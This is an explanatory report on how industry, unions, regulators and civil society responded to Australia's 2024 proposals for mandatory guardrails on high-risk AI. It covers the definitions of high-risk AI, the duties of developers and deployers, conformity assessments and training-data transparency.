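# How industry and civil society responded to Ed Husic's proposed mandatory guardrails for AI

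## The 2024 proposals and who responded

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten binding duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). Ed Husic, Minister for Industry and Science from June 2022 to May 2025, opened the proposals to public comment for four weeks. Companies, industry bodies, charities, universities, unions and individuals made more than 300 submissions. Most respondents supported regulation, but they disagreed about which AI the duties should cover, what compliance would cost, and whether Parliament should pass a new AI Act or amend existing laws.

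Australia's consumer, privacy, anti-discrimination and copyright laws, among others, already applied to AI. But few rules dealt with how an organisation builds an AI system or prepares it for release. The guardrails were intended as preventative (ex ante) regulation, which applies before harm occurs rather than providing remedies afterwards.

### From discussion paper to proposals

Husic began with a discussion paper on 1 June 2023, roughly six months after the release of ChatGPT. *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the government wanted to know whether Australia needed further measures, binding or voluntary, to reduce the risks of AI and raise public trust in it. The consultation ran until 4 August and drew 510 submissions. While it was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government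 unlawfully used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, suggests that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, reported that respondents broadly agreed voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient where a system could cause harm. Almost all wanted the government to act, but they already differed on how. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. The government did not choose between these approaches. It committed to considering mandatory safeguards in settings where harm would be difficult or impossible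 to reverse, and to leaving low-risk uses largely alone.

Husic appointed a temporary AI Expert Group of twelve to work out the detail, and it first met on 2 February 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) said its term would end on 30 June, though Aaronson and Moreno say it operated until 30 September. Most members were academics or lawyers. They included the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the Indigenous intellectual property specialist Terri Janke and the former human rights commissioner Ed Santow, and the department's announcement described none of the twelve as an employee of a technology company. Santow had co-founded the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, which later made a submission, HTI (2024), commenting on ideas he had helped to shape.

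The Department of Industry, Science and Resources followed with its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, on 5 September 2024. The department argued that AI differs from earlier software in ways that matter for the law. An AI system can make decisions at great speed and scale, with no person involved at any stage. Often nobody can trace how it reached a result, which is a problem for both the person affected and a regulator trying to enforce the law. The department gave examples of past harm: hiring software that discriminated by sex or ethnicity, a facial recognition match that led police to arrest an innocent man, and image generators trained on First Nations artworks without the artists' permission.

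Officials also had an economic motive. They believed low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI, and Husic said in the release *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024) that "we need more people to use AI". The release included an estimate by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. At the launch, Husic made a much smaller claim, describing the upper figure as a total between then and 2030.

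Husic's case against relying on goodwill rested on a survey of businesses, the Responsible AI Index. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources transcript *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, he said that around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third were following best practice. The department reported that organisations had adopted an average of 12 of the 38 responsible practices the index covered.

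### The guardrails and the voluntary standard

In plain words, and in the order given in the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, the guardrails would require organisations to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, staff capability and a plan for complying with the rules.
2. Set up a process for finding and reducing risks.
3. Protect AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data.
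4. Test models and systems, and monitor them once in use.
5. Make sure that a person can control the system or step in.
6. Tell end users when AI plays a part in decisions, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content.
7. Give people affected by AI a way to challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain, so that they can deal with the risks.
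9. Keep records that allow outsiders to assess compliance.
10. Carry out conformity assessments, which are checks before release and again later, to show and certify that the system meets the guardrails.

These duties would apply only to high-risk AI. The department defined that category partly by a system's known or foreseeable uses and partly by whether it was a general-purpose model, one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. It defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications, and a deployer as anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. A company that merely bought a tool for ranking job applicants would therefore have duties too.

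The department offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law. Option 1, the domain-specific approach, would add them to existing laws, sector by sector. Option 2, framework legislation, would define them in a single law, but they would be binding only once Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Option 3, an AI Act, would be a new economy-wide law with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator.

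Husic left penalties and timing open. He declined to predict whether the rules would be in place before the election due in May 2025, according to The Nightly's *Industry Minister Ed Husic flags crackdown on ‘risky’ artificial intelligence*.

Businesses could immediately start using a companion document, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the responsible use of AI, wrote it for all Australian organisations, whether or not their AI was high-risk. The first version dealt mainly with deployers that rely on outside developers. Nine of its ten guardrails were almost word for word the same as the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth asked organisations to consult the people with a stake in their AI, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness, whereas the mandatory version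 would have required conformity assessments to certify compliance. In October 2025 the department published a shorter successor, the Guidance for AI Adoption, with six practices.

### First reactions

Expert comment came quickly and was mostly favourable. The Australian Science Media Centre collected remarks from more than two dozen academics and heads of learned bodies in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*. Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, urged the government to introduce the mandatory guardrails quickly. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems at the University of Queensland, noted that people affected by Robodebt had no process for contesting the system's output, a gap the seventh guardrail addresses.

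Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, was the sharpest critic. Cohney thought the duties were so general that they would produce a culture of compliance, in which companies hire an auditor to tick boxes on a spreadsheet and nobody does the harder work of writing rules for particular industries. This objection is serious because most of the ten duties ask an organisation to set up a process but leave open how good the result must be. Cohney also argued that the European Union's risk-based approach had raised costs without improving safety. That argument is weaker because the EU's AI Act had only just come into force and its duties were to start in stages over the next two years, so there was little experience to judge it by.

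Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University worried that the first guardrail, with its accountability processes and compliance strategies, would probably put small firms off AI altogether. He also thought that two nearly identical lists of ten guardrails would confuse non-specialists. Walsh, who had sat on the expert group, welcomed the guardrails but thought the biggest risk was underinvestment in Australian AI research. Cosmos' *Government’s new “AI guardrails” draw mixed response from experts* ended his quotation at the remark that good regulation takes time, which reads like a warning against haste. But his full statement went on to say that he was concerned about how long the guardrails would take.

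Business was friendly to the proposals at this stage. In its summary for members, the Tech Council of Australia supported both the voluntary standard and the paper on mandatory safeguards, and praised the risk-based approach. It raised its reservations as questions about where the thresholds would lie, whether companies would assess themselves, and how regulators would enforce the rules. It also favoured options that drew on established regulators, an early sign of its opposition in October to a new AI Act.

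Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland researcher whose survey work the department had cited, said in the Scimex collection that a month was too short for the consultation and put civil society at a disadvantage against well-funded technology companies. The 2023 consultation had stayed open for about nine weeks. Two cases give Noetel some support, though they do not establish a pattern. The Tech Council scheduled its first member briefing for the day after the launch and a working group meeting for the following Tuesday. An AI safety advocacy group wrote on its page *Mandatory Guardrails* that it had made its own submission but had no time to coordinate the views of Australians for AI Safety, a wider campaign. The deadline did have some flexibility, at least for the Law Council of Australia, which lodged its submission on 9 October, five days late.

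### Who answered

Swan (2024), in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, reported for The Sydney Morning Herald on 16 October that the government had received 300 submissions and would release 256 of them that day. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published by 17 October. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page now gives the total as "over 300". Most respondents agreed to publication, but the department says technical problems during the consultation may have kept some submissions off the page. The public record is therefore incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell whether the missing submissions mostly take one side.

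Swan reported that Husic thought support for action on high-risk AI was overwhelming but opinion was divided over the approach. The government had concluded almost exactly the same thing from the 2023 consultation. After fifteen months of work, it had produced a list of duties, but the two camps were no closer to agreeing on the form of the law.

The Tech Council, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, and the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) spoke for the technology industry. AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based rules provided that they stayed flexible enough for innovation. Australia's four big banks also took a position, as did general business bodies such as Ai Group (2024) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors, in its submission *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*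 (2024).

The Australian Human Rights Commission called mandatory guardrails urgent. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024) drew on the law societies of three states. The consumer group CHOICE, which had also responded in 2023, wanted mandatory guardrails to protect consumers. The MEAA, the union for journalists and creative workers, told the government that people were already using generative AI to steal its members' work.

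Science and the universities were well represented. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), for example, paired its advice on the law with a call for national investment in AI. The think tanks that responded had quite different priorities. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) began from the concern that AI should benefit most Australians and not only large technology companies. *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) came from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank whose stated mission is to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation.

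Several public bodies, which belong to neither industry nor civil society, also made submissions. They included the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, and three regulators: the corporate regulator ASIC (*Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, 2024), the privacy regulator OAIC, and the online safety regulator eSafety (2024). The regulators had a particular stake in the outcome because the choice between existing laws and a new AI regulator would decide how much of the work they did.

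### What the submissions can show

A submission records an organisation's position and its reasons, and often points out faults that only those subject to the proposal would notice. A count of submissions is much weaker evidence, because respondents choose themselves and one submission may represent one person or many thousands. The AICD, for example, has more than 53,000 members and made one submission. An organisation's members may also disagree with each other. The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* acknowledged a diversity of views on campus and encouraged staff and students to write in separately. A simple tally also counts a company twice when it speaks both for itself and through its industry association.

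Neither the department nor any independent researcher appears to have published a systematic coding of the 2024 submissions, so the level of support cannot be given as a percentage. Husic called the support "overwhelming", but he was summarising responses to his own proposal and gave no published method. His description is plausible, because Swan also found a sense of urgency in most submissions.

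Aaronson and Moreno produced such a coding for the 2023 round, listing every published respondent and grouping them by how they described themselves. Of 447 published submissions, 161 came from individuals, 106 from firms, 66 from universities and other research bodies, 65 from non-profit organisations, 30 from business associations, 5 from government bodies and 14 from others. The results depend heavily on who does the sorting: individuals made up 36 per cent in this coding, but about 20 per cent in the government's. The 63 unpublished submissions cannot explain the difference, since even if none of them came from individuals, 161 is still 32 per cent of all 510. Officials must have classified some of the same people differently, perhaps by counting academics who wrote under their own names as part of the research sector.

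Aaronson and Moreno also judged that Australia had consulted its citizens and acknowledged their comments without really responding to them. That seems harsh for the period up to September 2024, when the government proposed the kind of binding safeguards most respondents had asked for. Their point about scale is harder to dispute, since the 510 submissions of 2023 amount to about one for every 50,000 Australians, and the 2024 round drew fewer.

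Surveys are a better guide to public opinion because they include people who had not volunteered a view. Nicole Gillespie of the University of Queensland, commenting for Scimex, reported that 70 per cent of Australians in a 2023 survey believed AI regulation was necessary, and that only a third considered existing laws and safeguards sufficient. These results support Husic's claim that Australians wanted stronger protection, but they do not establish which systems a law should treat as high-risk or who should pay for testing.

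## Which AI should count as high-risk

The guardrails would bind an organisation only if its AI was high-risk, so the reach of the whole scheme depended on that definition. For AI with known or foreseeable uses, the department set out six principles in its proposals paper. Organisations would assess their own systems by considering:

- (a) the risk of unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law, along with Australia's international human rights obligations
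- (b) the risk of harm to a person's safety or health, whether physical or mental
- (c) the risk of damage to a person's legal position, of defamation, or of other effects that are "similarly significant"
- (d) the risk of harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) the risk of harm to the Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law
- (f) how severe and extensive the harms in (a) to (e) would be.

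The department intended principle (f) to keep minor risks out of the scheme. It suggested considering who would suffer the harm, how many people it would affect, how severe and likely it was, and how well any safeguards worked.

One of the department's borderline examples is an automated rostering system that ignores employees' caring duties, which it thought could be high-risk because it might discriminate and limit a person's ability to work. The department thought software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

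Suppose a supermarket chain uses the rostering system in every store, and a parent who has to take children to school keeps getting early shifts, turns them down and loses income. The loss is arguably a "similarly significant" effect under (c), and carers are a group under (d). Sex discrimination may also bring the case under (a), because women do more of the caring in most families. Under (f), the chain's size supports a high-risk classification, though less strongly if a manager routinely corrects the roster. The same software might therefore be high-risk in the chain but not in a café whose owner checks every shift. That is sensible, but a supplier selling to both would struggle to know in advance which rules applied.

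### The test of imminent harm

The AIIA objected that the department had not explained whether a system was high-risk if it met one principle, several or all of them. If one was enough, it argued, principles (a) and (e) were so broad that they would cover uses with little real risk. The department had partly answered this by writing that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole", which means weighing them together. But the AIIA was right that "severity and extent" came with no measure, and without one an organisation cannot tell when a system's risk is high enough to count.

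The University of Sydney, which favoured a new AI Act, shared industry's complaint that (f) was too unclear to apply. It wanted ratings for whether harm was reversible, how long it lasted, how widely it spread and whether it fell on vulnerable groups. It also asked whether organisations should judge the risk before or after adding safeguards. The answer seems to be after, since the department's suggested considerations included how well safeguards worked. That would let a company escape the duty to test its safeguards by deciding that they were good and that its system was therefore not high-risk.

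In its *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia asked how large a part AI must play in a decision to count as high-risk, for example when a model supplies one of many inputs to an economic forecast. The same question arises when an AI rostering system drafts a roster for a manager to approve.

The AIIA wanted a much higher bar, with the definition emphasising principle (b), on health and safety, so that a system would be high-risk only if it posed a "clear and imminent threat of harm". The supermarket's roster would not meet this test, since losing shifts costs a parent money but rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. A roster that left a truck driver without rest might meet it. The CV scanner would probably not count as high-risk, although the department had treated it as a clear case.

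Imminence is an awkward test for preventative regulation. A developer has to classify a system before release, when it is not yet threatening anyone in particular, and discrimination often builds up through thousands of small decisions. The test also fits poorly with one of the AIIA's own examples of high-risk AI, the use of social scoring (rating people on their conduct) to deny people services, because being refused a service can do serious harm without any imminent threat to health.

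### Principles, lists and mixtures

The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, law enforcement and decisions about access to public services. The department preferred principles because a list might cover harmless uses within a risky field, but it asked respondents which approach they wanted. Per Capita wanted separate lists of specific high-, medium- and low-risk activities to prevent confusion. Ai Group, in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), supported principles with clearer examples but disliked a simple division between high-risk and everything else. It pointed to Australia's fire danger ratings as a graded system that people understand.

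The Human Technology Institute made the most developed case for defining high-risk AI by principles. It proposed a matrix for organisations to weigh factors including the field of use, effects on human rights, the likelihood of harm and any public benefit. It compared an AI tool that manages a hospital's stationery with one that a supermarket uses to match shoppers' faces to social media profiles without permission. A list that covered all of healthcare would include the harmless stationery tool, but the supermarket tool might be left out because shops seem a low-risk setting.

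The example is a stronger objection to some lists than to others. Canada's draft covered AI "in matters relating to health care", which could well include stationery. The EU's list names narrower tasks, such as deciding whether someone is eligible for care, and includes some biometric identification wherever it takes place. The EU also exempts some narrow procedural tasks. The institute accepted that exceptions could refine a list, but argued that they would take away the simplicity that was its main attraction.

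The AIIA and the Australian Human Rights Commission both asked for a mix of principles and a list, but their proposals were very different. The AIIA wanted a short list, reviewed regularly and expanded cautiously, with imminent harm as the threshold. The Commission, in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), wanted principles broad enough to cover the full range of human rights, plus a list of uses that would automatically be high-risk. AI not on the list could still qualify under the principles.

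Respondents also disagreed about what a list of uses should do. For the Human Rights Commission, listing a use would settle whether it was high-risk. Swinburne University of Technology (2024) supported a list that could be updated, but only to illustrate the principles, not to define high-risk AI. The Productivity Commission, in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), also thought examples could help as guidance, but warned that an incomplete or outdated list gives false certainty.

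Whether the rostering system is high-risk under a list that names employment depends on the wording. The Human Rights Commission mentioned hiring, promotion and dismissal, but not rostering, so the parent would have to rely on its principles. The EU list includes AI that allocates tasks based on personal traits, which does not really describe software that ignores an employee's circumstances. It also includes AI used for decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, which fits better. A list that simply named "employment" would cover the rostering system, but also the payroll tool, unless it had an exception like the EU's for narrow procedural tasks.

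Someone would have to settle hard cases whether high-risk AI was defined by principles or by a list. Despite their different definitions, the Human Technology Institute and the AIIA both wanted a process for this. The institute wanted organisations to be able to ask an independent authority to review their self-assessments, and the AIIA wanted a way to resolve disputes when a developer did not think its listed system was high-risk.

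### Compared with what?

All these definitions start from the harm that an AI system might do. The Productivity Commission argued that this is the wrong starting point, because harm also occurs without the system. A regulator should compare a self-driving car with a competent, licensed human driver rather than with a world without road deaths. A diagnostic tool in a remote town might make mistakes and still help a health worker more than having no tool. On this view, the government should regulate only if the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the cost of the rules.

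This is persuasive for the remote town, where a rule that delayed the tool could leave patients worse off. Hiring is a harder case. If a tool discriminates exactly as often as human recruiters do, it adds no harm by the Productivity Commission's comparison, which suggests that it needs no special rules.

But harm can be spread differently across people even when the average is the same. Suppose a qualified applicant applies for five jobs, and each recruiter has a 1 in 5 chance of rejecting her unfairly. If the recruiters err independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers use the same tool, with the same error rate, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 1 in 5. The average number of unfair rejections is one in both cases, but the shared tool is far more likely to leave her rejected by every employer. Human recruiters share prejudices,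 so the real gap would be smaller, though it would not necessarily disappear.

The Productivity Commission could reply that discrimination is already unlawful, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But the Australian Human Rights Commission argued that a rejected applicant may be unable to prove discrimination when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its decision. A duty to explain could therefore help her even if the tool was no worse than a person. An employer also cannot know that its tool matches human recruiters until someone has tested it, and testing is one of the duties that the high-risk label would trigger. The comparison with human recruiters is therefore more useful for judging test results than for deciding who has to test.

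If the supermarket's rostering software assigns shifts that clash with the school run, the Productivity Commission's approach would count that as a harm only if the manager the software replaced used to avoid such clashes.

### What unions wanted

Unions cared more about making sure the law covered AI at work than about the wording of the principles. In *Victorian Unions' Response to the Proposed Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Victorian Trades Hall Council asked for workplace AI risk assessments, union oversight of workplace systems and a public register of high-risk AI. These measures might help the supermarket employee more than a definition would, because colleagues and union representatives probably know who has caring duties.

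The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union body, took a similar position after a Senate committee reported in November 2024. The committee had recommended that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include systems that affect people's rights at work, according to The Nightly's *Unions call for worker centric AI laws*. In *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse*, the ACTU welcomed the conclusion that such systems are high-risk. It also called for mandatory consultation of employees about AI in 2025, according to iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*.

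In *The Future of Work* (2025), an Australian House of Representatives committee went further and recommended treating AI used for "employment related purposes" as high-risk, a phrase broad enough to include both rostering and payroll tools. The law firm HFW advised employers in New South Wales to check whether planned state rules on "digital work systems" would also cover their automated rostering.

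MEAA (2024), the union for media and creative workers, warned that generative AI could put many of its members out of work and worsen conditions for others. The definition handles this concern badly. Principle (e), on harm to the economy and society, comes closest to covering it, but organisations would apply the principle to one system at a time, while job losses on that scale would come from many employers adopting many tools.

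### General-purpose models

The department proposed general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as a second category of high-risk AI. It argued that nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model, and that by the time a danger becomes clear it may be too late to prevent it. The department described the GPAI category as relating only to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but its definition was far broader. It included any model that people could adapt to a variety of purposes, and the department proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them.

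The Reserve Bank of Australia gave an example of how broadly the definition of general-purpose AI might apply. A simple statistical model that classifies flowers is narrow AI, but someone could rework it to classify trees. If that counts as adapting the model rather than redesigning it, the flower classifier might be general-purpose, and therefore high-risk.

The AIIA opposed treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, citing customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications as low-risk uses. The University of Sydney considered its own chatbot, which answered questions about university policy, safe for selected staff who understood its limits but possibly high-risk if released unchanged to students. The university also asked whether the department meant to cover only general-purpose models or every system built on them. If the supermarket's supplier built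 its rostering software on such a model, the model's developer would have duties either way, but it was unclear whether the supplier and the supermarket would too.

The Productivity Commission wanted the government to wait to see how GPAI developed, because it thought rules for hypothetical harms would probably be either ineffective or too strict. It also thought Australia should generally follow international rules on AI. These recommendations are in tension, since the EU had already decided to impose some duties on all GPAI models and more on those that posed "systemic risk". Waiting is also a better policy for harms that a government can reverse than for the catastrophic harms the department had in mind, such as the use of AI in weapons.

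Some respondents did want rules for these models, though not necessarily the same rules for all of them. Ai Group called their inclusion "understandable" given the potential for unforeseen risks, but asked for clearer indicators. Good Ancestors, an AI safety advocacy group, supported meaningful duties for developers of the most advanced systems. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, it argued that a single set of duties for all AI would overregulate some systems, underregulate others, or both. The Human Technology Institute had not reached a view.

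One way to identify the most advanced models is to measure the computation used to train them. The department asked about thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 "FLOPS", which its glossary defined as floating-point operations per second. That is a measure of a computer's speed, and 10^25 operations per second is far beyond any existing machine. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25) and President Biden's 2023 executive order (10^26) instead count the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 29 days to reach 10^25, and ten times as long to reach 10^26.

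Under the EU's law, a model above the lower threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The AIIA objected that such a threshold confuses computing power with risk and would soon be out of date. The University of Sydney preferred to assess a model's context, impact and potential for unexpected behaviour, with expert panels reviewing the indicators over time. Both had a point. Developers find ways to get more ability from the same computation, and the amount of computation doesn't show whether a roster treats parents fairly. But a developer can estimate that amount before training begins, and a threshold would have exempted the small language models that the AIIA wanted to protect.

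### Bans and exemptions

Some respondents thought that even the full set of guardrails would be too weak for certain uses. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted to prohibit social scoring and sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people). It also asked for a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects until Parliament passed a specific law. The Victorian Trades Hall Council wanted to ban all use of AI in industrial relations.

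The AIIA was less clear about whether it wanted some uses banned. Under the heading "Blacklist", it listed manipulation that exploits vulnerable people, social scoring to control access to services, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. But it introduced these as examples of high-risk uses, and a company could lawfully sell a high-risk system once it had met the guardrails.

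The Human Technology Institute proposed letting a minister prohibit technologies that restricted human rights without justification. Its example was facial recognition that claims to detect a person's emotions or sexual orientation, when used to make significant decisions. The University of Sydney also wanted a prohibited category in the law, so that the government could add new uses quickly. The Productivity Commission disagreed, arguing that bans on general-purpose technologies remove the benefits along with the harms, and that the government should first consider enforcing existing laws better. Parliament had just made it a crime, without an AI Act, to share sexual deepfakes, which partly supports the Commission's case.

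The AIIA also wanted a "whitelist" of beneficial uses, starting with cyber defence, so that the guardrails would not hold back tools that protect people from attack. The aim is reasonable, but exempting a whole purpose has the same fault that critics found in lists. Cyber defence includes tools that block malicious software as well as tools that monitor employees and lock them out of their accounts, and only the latter obviously threaten anyone's rights.

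The largest possible exemption was for defence and national security, which the department proposed to treat separately, as the United States and the EU do. The Human Technology Institute opposed a blanket exemption because these agencies may use AI for intrusive surveillance or in weapons. It wanted an independent body to decide each exemption request. It cited Australia's work safety law as a precedent for narrow exemptions. Under that law, the Chief of the Defence Force can, with a minister's approval, set aside particular provisions for particular activities. For example, Defence does not have to report deaths and injuries on overseas operations immediately, but the rest of the law still applies to it.

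## What the duties would require and cost

An organisation whose AI was high-risk would still need to know which duties were its own. The department proposed to divide them between developers and deployers, giving each task to whoever had the information and control to do it. Developers would do most of the work before release and deployers most of the work afterwards, as in these five guardrails:

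| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Data | Assess the quality of training and test data, record its origin and store it securely | Assess and protect any data it adds |
| 4. Testing | Test the model, and refine the system after release | Watch for new risks in use |
| 7. Complaints | No separate duty | Give affected people a way to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the system's abilities, risks and limits | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
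| 10. Conformity assessment | Assess the system before release | Possibly reassess it after retraining or other changes |

The AIIA objected that the definitions of developer and deployer overlapped. It feared that a deployer would become a developer if its system's outputs went back into training the model, and that ordinary end users would count as deployers. The department did not intend the guardrails to apply to end users, but its definitions allow someone to be both. An accountant who asks a chatbot to draft advice for a client is an end user because they interact with the system, and a deployer because they use it to provide a service.

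If the supermarket chain buys its rostering software and retrains it on five years of its own rosters, it would count as a developer on a plain reading of the department's definition, which includes anyone who adapts a model. It would have to test the system, keep technical records and assess conformity before using it, while relying on the supplier for information about the original training data. If the chain only sets a maximum shift length, it is probably just a deployer, though "adapts" could be read to cover that too.

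The department asked respondents how much a deployer should be able to change a system before becoming a developer. It pointed to the EU's rule, under which a company takes on a developer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or supplies it under its own name. Under that rule, a chain that only changed the settings would probably remain a deployer. Whether retraining counted as a substantial modification would still be open to dispute. A reseller that put its brand on unchanged software would become a developer.

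The AIIA suggested separating model developers, application developers and deployers, and relying on contracts in the short term to divide responsibility among them. Three roles would describe the supermarket's supply chain better than two. Relying on contracts is a weaker proposal, because a café has little power to bargain with a software supplier, and the employee whose shifts change is not a party to the contract.

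BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade body for software companies, also made a submission. BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a presentation to a Colorado task force that September, praised the state's AI law for distinguishing developers from deployers.

### Who would check

A conformity assessment under guardrail 10 would use the organisation's own records, and the organisation could tell the public once it was certified. The department left open whether the developer, an outside firm or a government body would do the assessment. It thought the answer might change over time, depending on how many qualified assessors there were.

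The paper was also inconsistent about whether a deployer that retrained a system after release would have to arrange a new assessment. The description of guardrail 10 required one, but in the table of duties one "may be required". If the supermarket retrained its software every quarter, it could need four extra assessments a year.

The AIIA opposed compulsory outside audits, arguing that AI auditors had no agreed professional standards, in Australia or elsewhere, and no governing body to set or enforce them. It said companies with the capacity to do so should be able to show compliance through their own processes. The EU lets developers assess themselves for most uses on its high-risk list, including employment, so this request was not unusually lenient. But the lack of standards is a reason to delay compulsory audits, or to accredit auditors first, rather than to rule audits out for good.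 The AIIA also did not explain who would check companies that lacked the capacity to check themselves.

In a CHOICE survey of 1,058 households in early 2024, 69 per cent agreed that the government should have an independent third party assess the risks of AI products before release, and 77 per cent agreed that it should require businesses to assess the risks. Respondents could agree with both statements. Neither mentioned cost or delay, so the results don't show whether people would accept higher costs or delays in return for independent checks. CHOICE wrote that technology firms should not be trusted to regulate themselves, but it did not recommend compulsory audits. It wanted a regulator with civil and criminal penalty powers.

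Without outside review, the same company could decide whether its system was high-risk, test it, judge the results and certify it. An auditor who only ticks boxes, as Shaanan Cohney had warned, would not help much. A regulator could instead inspect a sample of self-assessments, using the records that guardrail 9 would require organisations to hand over on request. That would be cheaper than auditing every system and would still give companies a reason to assess themselves honestly.

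### Training data

Under guardrail 3, organisations would have to obtain their training data legally and disclose its sources, though the department did not specify to whom. Guardrail 8 would require developers to describe those sources to deployers, with allowance for trade secrets, and guardrail 9 would require them to keep a description of the datasets for the authorities.

The AIIA argued that disclosing training data and how companies collected it would expose valuable commercial secrets. It cited guardrails 3 and 6, but guardrail 6 is about telling people when they are dealing with AI. The duty to inform deployers is in guardrail 8, which makes an allowance for trade secrets. That addresses part of the objection, but guardrail 3 has no such allowance.

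It also argued that knowing what went into a model does not tell a deployer whether the model will work for a particular task, and that testing outputs is more informative. This is largely right for the supermarket, which could test the software on invented employees who differ only in their caring duties and compare the shifts they receive. Knowing about the data would still help it choose the tests. If the supplier had used only rosters from warehouses with full-time staff, the chain would know to test carefully how the software treats part-time employees. A test can also mislead if the model has already learned from the test examples.

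Creative workers had another reason to want disclosure. A journalist cannot easily tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer copied her articles, so output tests do not address this concern. MEAA told the government that developers were scraping its members' work without their knowledge, consent or compensation, and called for a law forcing companies to disclose their use of data. In a survey of its members, 75 per cent were concerned about the theft of creative or intellectual work, compared with 59 per cent about job losses. The music rights organisation APRA AMCOS, in *Artificial Intelligence guardrails praised* (2024), welcomed the proposed transparency about datasets on the day Husic announced it.

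In *Australia's proposed guardrails for high risk AI and copyright law* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024), the legal scholar Rita Matulionyte explained that rights holders need this information to license their work or enforce their rights. Australia has neither the broad "fair use" defence of American law nor a copyright exception for text and data mining, so a developer that copies works there has fewer defences. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) reports that copyright holders in the United States had brought more than forty legal actions against AI producers.

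Disclosing data sources would not in itself compensate the people whose work was used. The Copyright Agency (2024), which collects licence fees for writers, artists and publishers, welcomed the proposed requirements to use lawfully obtained data and disclose its sources. It considered the Copyright Act fit for purpose and opposed changing it, but wanted a separate law to compensate Australians when companies used their work to train AI overseas and sold the resulting products in Australia. It was still seeking compensation for overseas training in December 2025 (Copyright Agency, 2025).

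One possible compromise is the EU's requirement that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. A developer could use a summary to show authors where it got its material without revealing how it filtered that material, though a list of sources can itself be useful to a competitor. Later that October, the AIIA (2024) repeated its warning against "indiscriminate disclosure" in a separate copyright consultation. The Attorney-General's Department ran that consultation, so the industry department could not settle the matter alone.

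The dispute also depended on the definition of high-risk AI. The guardrails would cover most of the models that worried artists only because the department proposed to include all general-purpose models. If the government had accepted the AIIA's objection to that proposal, the disclosure duty would not have applied to many of those models.

### Rights and explanations

The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted guardrail 2, on managing risk, to mention human rights expressly. It also wanted to require developers and deployers to justify any limit their system placed on those rights, for example by showing that the public interest outweighed the harm. The first change would add little, because the department already expected organisations to identify risks using the high-risk principles, the first of which is about human rights. The second would add more, because a company that recorded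 a risk of discrimination and a plan to reduce it would also have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

Guardrail 7 would give people "sufficient information" to challenge an AI system's use or results, and the Commission also wanted that information to be understandable and accessible. If scheduling software keeps giving a parent early shifts because it ignores school hours, one sentence saying so would be more useful to her than forty pages of technical documents she may not understand.

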